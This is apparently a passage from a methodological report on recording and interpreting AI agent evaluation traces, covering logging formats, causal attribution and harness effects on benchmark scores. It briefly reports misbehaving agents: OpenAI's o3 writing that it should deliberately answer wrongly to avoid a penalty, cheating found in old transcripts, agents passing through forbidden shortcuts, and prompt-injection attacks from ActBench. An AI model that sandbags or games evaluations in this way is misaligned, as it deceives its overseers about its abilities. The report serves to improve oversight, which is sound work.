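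The verification label was the least reliable. It matched a human reviewer's label on 67 of 81 traces, but the reviewer found no verification in 75 of the 81, so a detector that labelled every trace "no" would have agreed more often. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.29. Of the 14 disagreements, 12 arose because the detector counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the model was stuck in a loop. Two other people who labelled traces without seeing the automatic labels also had a κ of only 0.29 with each other. Improving the detector alone may not solve this, since people do not agree on what counts as verification.

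Adeniji and colleagues also obtained very different numbers from the same traces by changing the detector or the rule for excluding runs:

| Measurement | First figure | Second figure |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b: errors whose effect the detector could not decide, before and after its revision | 12 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| nemotron-3-ultra: the same | 56 of 155 | 6 of 155 |
| gpt-oss-20b: correct answers on chemistry tasks, with server faults counted as failures and then excluded | 52% | 97% |
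| nemotron-3-ultra: correct arithmetic answers, in all runs and then only in runs with an answer | 83.1% | 95.3% |

The 97% is probably too high. The server failed when gpt-oss-20b requested several lookups at once, so the excluded questions may have been harder than the rest. For nemotron-3-ultra, a run without an answer may well be the model's own failure, and 95.3% is a different measure rather than a correction.

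The researchers used their own detectors, so the error rates do not carry over to other software, but other detectors raise the same problem of interpretation. To compare a "verification rate" across two reports, readers need each detector's rule and version, the number of traces to which it could apply, and its agreement with human labels.

### Which parts of a decision can be reconstructed?

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) examines what an investigator could recover from the trace formats of six widely used toolkits. A program looked for seven properties in one example trace from each toolkit and classified each property as complete, partial, missing or opaque. "Opaque" means the information exists but outsiders cannot inspect it.

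| Property | Complete | Partial | Missing | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy behind the decision | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Identity of the operator | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scope of authorisation | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model's reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Action taken | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State after the action | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Overall completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, counting each partial property as half. The action was recoverable from every example, but the policy behind it was recoverable from only half.

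This is weak evidence about the toolkits. Solozobov worked alone, applied his own program and schema, and used hand-made examples that came with the program instead of traces from real use. The example for Amazon's Bedrock Agents counts as complete on policy because it includes a step that names "refund-policy-v3". Without that step, the same toolkit would have scored "missing". The pilot shows that a trace can record an action in full and still omit the rule and authority behind it, but it does not support a ranking of vendors.

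### Formats in use

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It divides work into spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call. Its conventions for generative AI give these spans common names and fields. The conventions are still unfinished, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

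A change in the version of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions can look like a change in an agent's behaviour. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for the old name finds nothing in traces that use only the new one. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that existing software should keep its older version of the conventions by default, so two current installations may produce different fields.

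In Solozobov's example, the OpenTelemetry trace identified the operator but lacked the policy, the scope of authorisation and the state after the action. He attributes this to the conventions, which do not require that information. Evaluators can add fields, but other people's software may not recognise them.

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for running evaluations. In the institute's study of 6,390 transcripts, an Inspect run consisted of system messages, user messages, model responses and tool outputs. None of these message types is specifically for recording a gate decision or an acting identity. If the harness returns a denial as a tool output, readers have to recognise it from the wording. Evaluators who use Inspect should therefore state whether their logs record approvals and denials as separate events.

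The minimum action-evidence bundle covers privileges and gates most directly. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose it for actions that change something outside the agent. It has seven elements:

- the acting identity and the scope of its authority
- the policy version and the decision made under it
- the state on which the decision relied
- the proposed action with its final arguments
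- the outcome at the gate, including any human override
- a reference to the external effect, such as an order number
- a link to the full trace, optionally with proof that the gate ran

Koch and Wellbrock give the example of a purchasing agent that waits for approval and then records the approval but not who gave it. The purchase may be acceptable, but nobody can establish that later. They derived the bundle from 24 sources and have not tested it. The bundle is required only for actions that change something, so an agent that looks up a stranger's order would not have to produce one.

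| Format | Identity and authority | Gate decisions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | Identity present in Solozobov's example, authority missing | Policy missing in the same example | In development |
| Messages in the institute's Inspect study | No message type of their own | No message type of their own | Used for evaluations |
| Minimum action-evidence bundle | Both required | Policy version, decision and overrides required | Untested proposal |

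### Completeness, sampling, retention and privacy

Evaluators can check that traces are complete by comparing them with a system log. For example, payments in the shop's ledger should match executed payments in the traces one to one. A mismatch may mean that the agent found a route the harness does not record, such as the shop's administration page.

The agent should not be able to edit its own trace. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection: none, a log that only accepts new entries, a log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, and a log with digital signatures. Added delay is a poor reason for choosing the weakest. Aegis, a tool that checks each call before it runs and signs the record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model's response typically takes one to 30 seconds.

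Some operators save storage by keeping only a sample of their traces, which works for common events but not for rare ones. If 2 of 100 runs contain a forbidden refund and the operator keeps 10 runs at random, there is an 81% chance that it keeps neither. Keeping only failed runs is worse for some questions, because it discards every run in which the agent passed by taking a forbidden shortcut. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how often a behaviour occurs in passes and in failures, which requires traces of both.

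Evaluators also need to keep traces long enough to analyze them again when new questions come up. CAISI found cases of cheating by searching old transcripts, which it could not have done if it had kept only the scores.

Full traces may contain customers' data, trade secrets or answers that would spoil a benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymising them and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. The method of redaction affects what readers can check. If the shop replaces each customer's name with a fixed label such as "customer 17", readers can still tell whether two requests came from the same person, but if it removes delivery dates, they can't check compliance with the 30-day rule.

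Fields missing from a run's record are hard to restore later. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that investigators can identify which agent wrote it. When all the agents' names were missing, the method attributed only 21% to 24% of the output correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

### Stated reasoning

Many traces include text in which the model explains what it is doing. Kirgis and colleagues consider this text especially important because it may show an intention before any action does. They cite OpenAI's o3, which wrote that it should deliberately answer questions wrongly to avoid a penalty. Such a passage is a good reason to examine the run more closely.

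However, the explanation may not describe the process that produced the action. In one of Adeniji and colleagues' traces, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6 without mentioning the discrepancy. The visible text does not show why the model rejected the 5. The model may have noted the error, but in reasoning that its provider did not return.

Models also differ in how much they write. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, one model wrote no commentary in more than 75% of its messages. A search of that model's traces for statements about breaking a rule would find few, even if it had broken rules. The schema should keep reasoning separate from actions, so that evaluators can count actions the same way for every model, and should mark the reasoning as complete, summarised or withheld.

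### What to state

Study A could describe its traces as follows:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Schema | Refund trace, version 1.1, published with a definition of every field |
| Events recorded | Model responses, tool calls, gate decisions, messages and errors |
| Requested and executed actions | Separate fields, with the gate decision between them |
| Known gaps | Retries inside the payment service |
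| Empty values | "None" means that nothing happened. "Not recorded" means that the trace cannot tell |
| Reasoning | The provider's summary, in a field of its own |
| Completeness | Traces of all 100 runs. Every payment in the ledger matches a step |
| Automatic labels | None. The counts come directly from the fields |
| Redactions | A fixed label replaces each customer's name. Dates and amounts remain |
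| Retention and access | Two years. Independent evaluators can request the full traces |

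## Outcome linkage: association or demonstrated cause

A complete trace shows what an agent did before a run failed, but not whether changing one of those steps would have made the run succeed. Outcome linkage ties a condition or step of a run to its result. It covers at least four kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example from the refund shop |
|---|---|
| A feature of the trace occurs with an outcome | Runs in which the gate objected succeeded less often |
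| A change in configuration alters the average outcome | Turning the gate on raises the success rate by six points |
| A particular step caused a particular failure | Run 37 failed because the lookup returned an old delivery date |
| Using the agent changed a result in the world | Customers get their money sooner because the shop uses the agent |

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording reasoning in which writers label a claim as an association, an intervention or a counterfactual before they test it, and then apply the standard for that type. A claim about the gate's effect on the success rate is an intervention claim. The claim about run 37 is a counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened in a run that is already over. Chang and Chang have not yet tested whether such labels improve decisions.

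### Potential outcomes

Let Z be 1 if a run has the gate on and 0 if the gate is off. Each run then has two potential outcomes: Y(1) is its result with the gate on, and Y(0) is its result with the gate off, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. The causal effect on that run is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it directly, because the run happens under only one of the two settings. Evaluators can still estimate the average effect over many runs:

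E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Existing records give them a different quantity, the gap between the runs that had the gate and the runs that did not. That gap has two parts:

E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z=1] + (E[Y(0) | Z=1] − E[Y(0) | Z=0])

The first part is the gate's effect on the runs that had it. The part in brackets is the difference there would have been between the two groups' results with no gate. If the shop turns the gate on mainly for difficult requests, that difference is negative, and a useful gate can look harmful.

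### A gate that seems to do harm

Suppose the shop's gate checks every change to the database. If it finds a problem with a change, it "fires", and the agent can then revise its request. The shop sorts 1,000 past runs by whether the gate fired.

| Requests | Gate fired | Gate did not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 succeeded (90%) | 612 of 720 succeeded (85%) |
| Hard | 64 of 160 succeeded (40%) | 12 of 40 succeeded (30%) |
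| All | 136 of 240 succeeded (56.7%) | 624 of 760 succeeded (82.1%) |

Runs in which the gate fired had an overall success rate 25 percentage points lower than the other runs, but a higher success rate on both easy and hard requests. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because two thirds of the runs in which the gate fired involved hard requests, compared with 5% of the others. If both groups had the same mix of 80% easy and 20% hard requests, the success rates would be 80% when the gate fired and 74% when it did not. A significance test would not have revealed the problem, because the 25-point gap is about seven standard errors.

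The six-point advantage is only an association. Each gap within a group is less than 1.5 standard errors, so chance could explain it. Another explanation would remain even with far more data. An agent that gives up before requesting any change fails the task and cannot trigger the gate, so its run counts as a failure without a firing. Suppose this happened in 40 of the easy runs and 10 of the hard ones. Without those runs, the success rates when the gate did not fire are 612 of 680 (90%) and 12 of 30 (40%). The gate's apparent benefit disappears, because a firing partly indicated that the agent had got far enough to request a change.

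A buyer also cannot use the table to decide whether to have the gate. The gate was on in all 1,000 runs, so the data contain no example of Y(0).

Real benchmarks produce the same kind of misleading figure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined attacks on agents in ActBench, a collection of 24,000 recorded runs. In 84.9% of the attack runs that ended in an unsafe action, the malicious content had arrived in a response from an online service rather than in a local file. But the benchmark's designers had put the malicious content in a service response in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the 84.9% figure alone is not a reason to secure services first. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The interval includes 1, which would mean no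 difference, so the data do not show that either route is more dangerous.

### Random assignment and paired runs

The most direct way to remove the bracketed term is to assign the gate to runs at random. Difficult requests and other influences, including unrecorded ones, are then balanced between the two groups on average, so the difference in success rates estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. This estimate is often too imprecise to detect small effects. With 500 runs in each group and success rates near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so the test would probably miss an effect of two or three points.

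Evaluators can get more precision from the same number of runs if they try every request under both settings, as Im did in the tau2-bench gate experiment. Suppose 100 requests turn out as follows:

| | Succeeds with the gate off | Fails with the gate off |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the gate on | 70 | 12 |
| Fails with the gate on | 4 | 14 |

The gate raises success from 74% to 82%. The standard error of this eight-point gain is 3.9 points. It would have been 5.8 if the two sets of runs had used different requests, because differences in difficulty would have added to the variation. The gate did not necessarily cause the 12 requests to succeed. Results vary from run to run, so some of these differences would appear even between two identical configurations. Repeating each request several times under each setting would show how many of the differences are due to this variation.

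*Metis* (Yu, 2026), a study of software that sits between a model and the operations it requests, tested a scheduler that lets compatible tool calls overlap. Yu ran the same five calls in 30 pairs of runs, once with the scheduler and once with the calls run one at a time. Yu alternated the order because the second run might benefit from data the first had left in memory. The scheduler was faster in all 30 pairs. The median time fell from 26.0 to 14.1 milliseconds, and the mean saving was 12.3 milliseconds (95% interval, 11.7 to 13.0). This is strong evidence that the scheduler caused the saving on those five calls. Yu does not claim a general speed-up, because the workload was designed to have overlap and two of the calls included a programmed delay.

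### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes part of a system to find out what that part contributes. In Metis, an agent can start a child agent, which has two protections. A gate checks the child's requests, and a filter on the tool registry hides some tools to limit what the child can do. Yu tested the child with both protections and with neither.

| Gate | Tool filter | Unauthorised action | "Escape tools" visible to the child |
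|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Blocked | 0 of 5 |
| On | Off | Not tested | Not tested |
| Off | On | Not tested | Not tested |
| Off | Off | Took effect | 5 of 5 |

The gate and the filter together made the difference, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The gate may have blocked the action, but the filter might also have stopped it by hiding the tool the child needed. Yu acknowledges that the individual effects are unidentified. Each condition also had only one deterministic case, so the result is not an average over different actions.

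Removing one protection at a time would help, but could also mislead. If the gate and the filter can each block the action, removing either one alone changes nothing, and evaluators might conclude that neither matters. They need to test all four combinations of gate and filter to detect this.

A comparison that changes only one factor also needs repeated runs to show that the factor caused the outcome. In another test, Yu gave an agent the same software fault twice, once with automatic test results after each edit and once without. The repair made with test results passed the checks for that fault after 19 tool calls, while the one made without them failed after 33. Both runs failed the stricter criterion that Yu had set in advance, a clean result on the project's whole test suite. Yu declines to estimate an effect from this pair because the model might have taken a different path the second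 time anyway.

### Rerunning from a saved state

An average effect doesn't explain an individual failure. Even if a gate raises the success rate by eight points, a particular run may have failed for an unrelated reason. Evaluators commonly ask a person or a language model to read the finished trace and name the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that such a reader cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. MAST, a failure taxonomy they discuss, includes verification failures that its developers also often saw in successful runs.

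Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should run the counterfactual. For run 37, the evaluators would restore the shop and the harness to their state just after the lookup, replace the old delivery date in the agent's history with the correct one, and let the same agent continue, say 20 times. As a control, they would run 20 continuations from the same state with the history unedited. If 18 of the corrected continuations succeeded and only 3 of the controls did, the evaluators would have good evidence that the old date caused the failure.

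Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four kinds of change to the history:

- **Healed history** repairs an error in the record, or substitutes a record without errors.
- **A provenance swap** attributes the same text to a different source, such as a tool instead of the model itself.
- **A placebo history** has the same length but harmless content, which tests whether length alone is the problem.
- **Counterfactual injection** inserts an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

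Earlier experiments had already used each of them. One provenance swap on maths and logic problems kept the text of a wrong claim identical but switched its label between the model's own thought and a user, tool or memory message. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Editing the history does not undo what the agent has done. If the refund agent has already paid the wrong amount, a corrected history contradicts the ledger, and the agent continues in a situation that could never have arisen. Such a test measures only the effect of what the agent is shown. To measure all the effects of the error, evaluators have to restart the run from a point before the payment.

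**Checking the saved state.** A restored copy may differ from the original run in ways that do not appear in its files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 states in a simulated environment where tool calls failed at random. They replaced the model with a fixed program, so any divergence had to come from the environment or the restoration.

| Comparison | States that diverged, 5% tool failures | States that diverged, 20% tool failures |
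|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same random seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy and original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy and original run, with the random position saved | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved files were byte-for-byte identical, but they omitted the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the restored copies met tool failures at different points from the original run. Comparing the copies with one another did not reveal the fault because they all shared it. The final score did not reveal it either, because the program retried each failed call until it worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want reports to include a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unedited reference run.

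The paper does not establish how much such faults alter an actual model's behaviour. Exact replay may be impossible with a model on a provider's servers. In the paper's small test, identical requests were re-sent with the same seed, and none of four comparisons matched. Evaluators can then compare success rates over many continuations, with unedited continuations as the control. The proposed standard is untried, because neither of the paper's two measurements applies it in full.

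### What a record needs for causal attribution

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, a draft from September 2026, works out what a provider would have to record before anyone could test which step caused a decision. Mahale changes a step by redrawing its action from the agent's usual distribution. The effect is the average outcome after the redraw minus the outcome of the original run, and it depends on what happens to the later steps:

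- **Marginal total effect:** the later steps choose again with fresh randomness.
- **Total effect with common random numbers:** the later steps reuse their original random draws, though their actions can change if their inputs do.
- **Direct effect:** the later actions stay exactly as they were.
- **Mediated effect:** the total effect with common random numbers minus the direct effect. This is the influence that travelled through later steps.

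Mahale compared them on a constructed chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. Two idle steps have no influence on the outcome. A coin flip sets the value of the retrieval step. The execution step copies that value with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is half the retrieval value plus half the execution value, and in the original run both values were 1.

| Step | Marginal total effect | Total effect, common random numbers | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
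|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, before the retrieval | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Idle, after the retrieval | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

When a run is repeated from an idle step with fresh randomness, everything after that step is drawn again, including the retrieval, so the idle step looks exactly as important as the retrieval. Using common random numbers, meaning the same random draws in both runs, removes this error.

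However, they introduce a subtler one. In about one run in ten, the execution reverses the retrieval. The two halves of the outcome then add up to 0.5 whatever the retrieval was, so the retrieval's total effect is zero even though its direct effect has magnitude 0.25. A zero can also mean that the step had only one possible action, so redrawing it changes nothing. Mahale therefore warns against concluding from a zero that a step did nothing, and wants readers to check how often the redraw produced a different action.

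Attribution rules can also disagree because they define the cause differently. One existing rule defines it as the last step that could still change the outcome, which identified the execution in all 60 test runs. Choosing the step with the largest effect under common random numbers identified the retrieval in 52 of those runs. A report that names "the cause" should state which definition it used.

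**Random variation in language models.** A model draws each token, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution that depends on the preceding text. If that text changes, the same random number may select a different token. In Mahale's example with 32 possible tokens, the change moved 18% of the probability to other tokens. Reusing the random number kept the same token 41% of the time, while the best possible method, which needs both distributions, kept it 82% of the time. The 41% would differ with a real vocabulary, but the 82% depends only on how much probability moved.

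Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely token, does not guarantee an exact replay either. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, because the calculation varied with the load on the server. Mahale recommends that evaluators first measure how much unedited replays differ, and not report any effect smaller than that difference.

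The specification turns these needs into 12 requirements at four cumulative levels.

| Level | What a reader can do | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitor the system as a whole | Logs at whatever detail the provider chooses |
| L1 | Put the steps of a decision in order | R1: step identifiers and order. R2: the type of each step. R3: inputs and outputs. R4: a versioned outcome rule that uses no model |
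| L2 | Rerun one step with the rest of the randomness fixed | R5: the key behind each random draw. R6: the model's sampling distribution. R7: model, software and hardware versions. R8: which tools are safe to run again. R9: the external data each tool read |
| L3 | Contest an attribution | R10: records kept as long as the documentation. R11: a common key across companies. R12: effects with their signs, and the number of cases excluded |

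The basic trace fields for counting actions roughly meet level L1. Most of the additions at L2 take few resources, but R6 needs a lot of storage, and R5 cannot be added after the run. R4 would exclude any evaluation scored by a language model, since the judge's variation would enter every estimate. R8 matters for the refund agent because a replay with a live `issue_refund` would pay the customer again.

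No provider has tried the specification. Mahale checked the estimators only on small constructed chains, and published a plan for an experiment on a working system but did not run it. The requirements follow from the mathematics, but their practical value is unknown.

### Effects on real work

A controlled test can establish how a gate affects a benchmark score without showing whether an agent improves anything outside the test. Two studies of software developers illustrate how much the answer to that second question depends on the study's design.

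In June 2025, a software company issued a mandate to double its engineers' output of merged pull requests (packages of code changes) within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 before the mandate to 44.3 at the end of the study period.

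That before-and-after figure credits AI with everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on the month in which each developer began to use AI. They calculated a difference in differences:

effect = (change among developers who started using AI) − (change in the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same)

The result is causal only if both groups would have changed equally without AI (the parallel-trends assumption). Output was flat before developers adopted AI, which supports the assumption but doesn't rule out that some developers changed other working habits in the same month they started using it. The estimates also vary widely with the method.

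| Estimate | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Before and after the mandate | 109% |
| Main estimate, at the level of AI use in April 2026 | 46% |
| Average effect of adoption | 42% |
| The same, controlling for each calendar month | 22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna method | 18%, not significant |
| Borusyak method | 14%, not significant at the 5% level |

The last two methods compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. But their own estimate of 46% consists of a jump of about 12% when a developer starts and a larger part that grows with accumulated use. They call the larger part an association, because productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster. When they tried to measure the effect of new model releases, a fictitious release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect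 as the real ones. They concluded that they could not use their data to separate the effect of better models from that of the company's general increase in AI use.

They consider the study strong evidence that using AI raised the number of pull requests at this company, though the size of the increase is uncertain. It is weaker evidence of a gain in useful work, because the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and a count of pull requests does not measure the value of the code.

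In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether each task allowed AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast a 24% reduction in time, and afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust summary than "AI slows down developers".

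METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. Ten developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new participants took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) regards these figures as unreliable, even though it still randomly assigned whether AI was allowed on each task. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

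Random assignment makes a fair comparison only among the tasks that enter the trial and get finished. Suppose AI cuts the time spent on those tasks by 4%, but developers hold back one task in ten, on which it would cut the time by 50%. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the average saving is 8.6% (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50%), more than twice the measured figure. METR believes that its newer estimates are probably too low and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

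The company study and the original trial are consistent with each other. Becker and colleagues measured time per task with early-2025 tools, while He and colleagues counted pull requests as developers gained experience with later tools. The gain at the company was also small and not significant in repositories created before 2022, which most closely match the mature projects in METR's trial.

### Wording that each design permits

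A report should state the study design next to every causal claim and use wording that the design can support. "Was associated with" and "occurred more often in" suit a comparison of existing records, while "raised", "caused" and "because" require an intervention or a stated assumption.

| Design | Permitted wording | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Runs sorted by a feature of the trace | "Runs in which the gate fired succeeded less often" | "The gate lowered success" |
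| The same, grouped by difficulty | "Among hard requests, runs in which the gate fired succeeded more often" | "The gate helps with hard requests" |
| A judge's label on a finished trace | "The judge attributed the failure to the old delivery date" | "The old delivery date caused the failure" |
| Random assignment of runs | "Turning the gate on raised success by 6 points on average in this test", with an interval | "The gate rescued run 37" |
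| Paired runs on the same tasks | "On these 100 requests, the gate raised success by 8 points", with an interval | "The gate rescued 12 requests" |
| Repeated ablation of one factor | "With everything else fixed, removing the gate lowered success" | "The gate would matter as much in any configuration" |
| Ablation of two factors together | "Removing the gate and the tool filter let the action through" | "The gate blocked the action" |
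| Rerun from a saved state, with measured replay agreement | "Correcting the date raised success from 3 to 18 of 20 continuations" | "Old dates are the main cause of failures" |
| Difference in differences | "If trends were otherwise parallel, adopting AI raised the number of pull requests" | "The mandate doubled productivity" |
| Randomised trial in real work | "Allowing early-2025 tools lengthened these developers' tasks by 19%" | "AI slows developers down" |

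## When two results can be compared

Anyone who reads two published scores and concludes that one model is better has made a causal claim, because they attribute the gap to the models. Suppose one group reports that Model 1 handled 75% of a set of refund requests correctly, and another group reports 68% for Model 2. The argument against treating these 7 points as a difference between the models has three premises:

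1. An agent's score depends on its configuration as well as on its model.
2. The two groups used different configurations.
3. Readers cannot see the difference well enough to work out its effect.

If all three hold, readers cannot tell from the gap whether Model 1 is better, or by how much. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this an identification problem.

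The second premise often holds. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) evaluated nine models on nine benchmarks and looked for earlier results to compare with their own. Only two of the benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of their models with the same harness. The third premise can hold even when evaluators report everything they know. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name, and that services that resell access may deliver differently compressed versions of the same model. Zhu and colleagues add that one provider's safety filter may reject a prompt that another provider accepts, which then looks like a failure of the model.

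### How wrong the gap can be

Let s(m, k) be the success rate of model m under configuration k over an unlimited number of runs. Model 1 ran under configuration a and Model 2 under configuration b, so the difference between their scores is

D = s(1, a) − s(2, b) = [s(1, a) − s(2, a)] + [s(2, a) − s(2, b)]

The expression in the first pair of brackets is the model effect, which is the gap there would have been if both models had run under a. The rest is the configuration effect, the change in Model 2's score if it had run under a instead of b. If the configuration effect is at most d points in either direction, then

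D − d ≤ model effect ≤ D + d

With D = 7 and d = 10, the model effect lies between −3 and 17 points, so Model 1 could be much better or slightly worse. Readers can tell which model is better only if the gap is larger than d.

Chance widens the range further. The table allows 1.96 standard errors on each side and treats the two studies as independent.

| Runs in each study | Standard error of D | Range for the model effect |
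|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | −15.5 to 29.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | −6.9 to 20.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | −3 to 17 |

More runs reduce the sampling error but cannot make the range narrower than 20 points. With 100 runs in each study, the gap would have to exceed about 22.5 points to show which model is better.

A value of 10 for d is not extreme. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates the gap between the best and worst harness at 8.7 points, using a statistical model of scores across many benchmarks. But if a report omits the agent's privileges, readers have no reason to assume that d is at most 10. For example, a refund agent whose account can only view payments cannot score above 40%, however good its model is.

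### What changes when the configuration changes

Kapoor and colleagues provide some of the broadest evidence for the first premise, with 21,730 runs. They compared a general-purpose harness they had built with harnesses designed for particular benchmarks. The specialised harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. These harnesses differ in their prompts and control logic as well as their action surfaces.

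The effect was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

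| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort levels, so the like-for-like differences are in the last column. The harness also affects the measured gain from more reasoning. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points under the Standard harness and 1.9 under the Provider Adapter, where scores are already so close to 100% that they have little room to rise.

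According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Because ARC Prize ran Astra under both, readers can split this gap of 92.1 points:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

Astra leads by 54.9 points under the Standard harness. The other 37.2 points of its published lead come from the change of harness and effort level, so the published comparison ranked Astra correctly but greatly overstated its lead.

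Prompts and measures can also change how models rank. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) gave eight models 1,342 written situations and asked, for example, what an agent should do next or where a recorded run went wrong. When the prompt listed the possible kinds of error, gpt-5.4-mini came seventh at classifying them, with 81.8%. Without the list, it came first with 61.5%, although it led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only 0.2 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest on choosing next steps and on classifying errors with the list, but when a situation contained malicious text, it went ahead with the legitimate task in only 27.9% of cases, compared with 98.4% for gpt-5.4-mini.

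Mazaheri and Mazaheri stress that this is an illustration, not a ranking. The models described decisions without acting on them, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the situations and the correct answers, and nobody checked those answers against human judgement.

These comparisons and Anthropic's finding that computing limits can change coding scores by several points show that configuration matters, but none of them isolates the effect of the agent's privileges or gates.

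Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, reran SWE-bench Multilingual without the repositories' history and with network access only to approved package registries. Compared with the standard harness, the score differed by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, by 7.5 for Cursor's own Composer 2.5 and by 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 therefore changes by more than 8 points depending on these privileges, even when both models have the same ones. Cursor changed access to the history and the network together, so the results do not show which mattered more.

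Evidence on gates is weaker. Im's tests varied only the gates, and no difference was statistically significant after correction. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking conduct rules under five harnesses, one of which added a reviewer. Across all models, the average share of correct cases ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%. But qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first with the reviewer, at 93.6%, and last when it could reach the policy only through a search, at 82.1%. Those two harnesses differ in more than the reviewer, so the change in rank can't be attributed to a gate.

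### Why disclosure is not always enough

If every configuration raised or lowered all models equally, readers could subtract its effect. Often it does not, which statisticians call an interaction between model and configuration. Suppose these are the true success rates on the refund requests:

| | Configuration a | Configuration b |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 82% | 70% |
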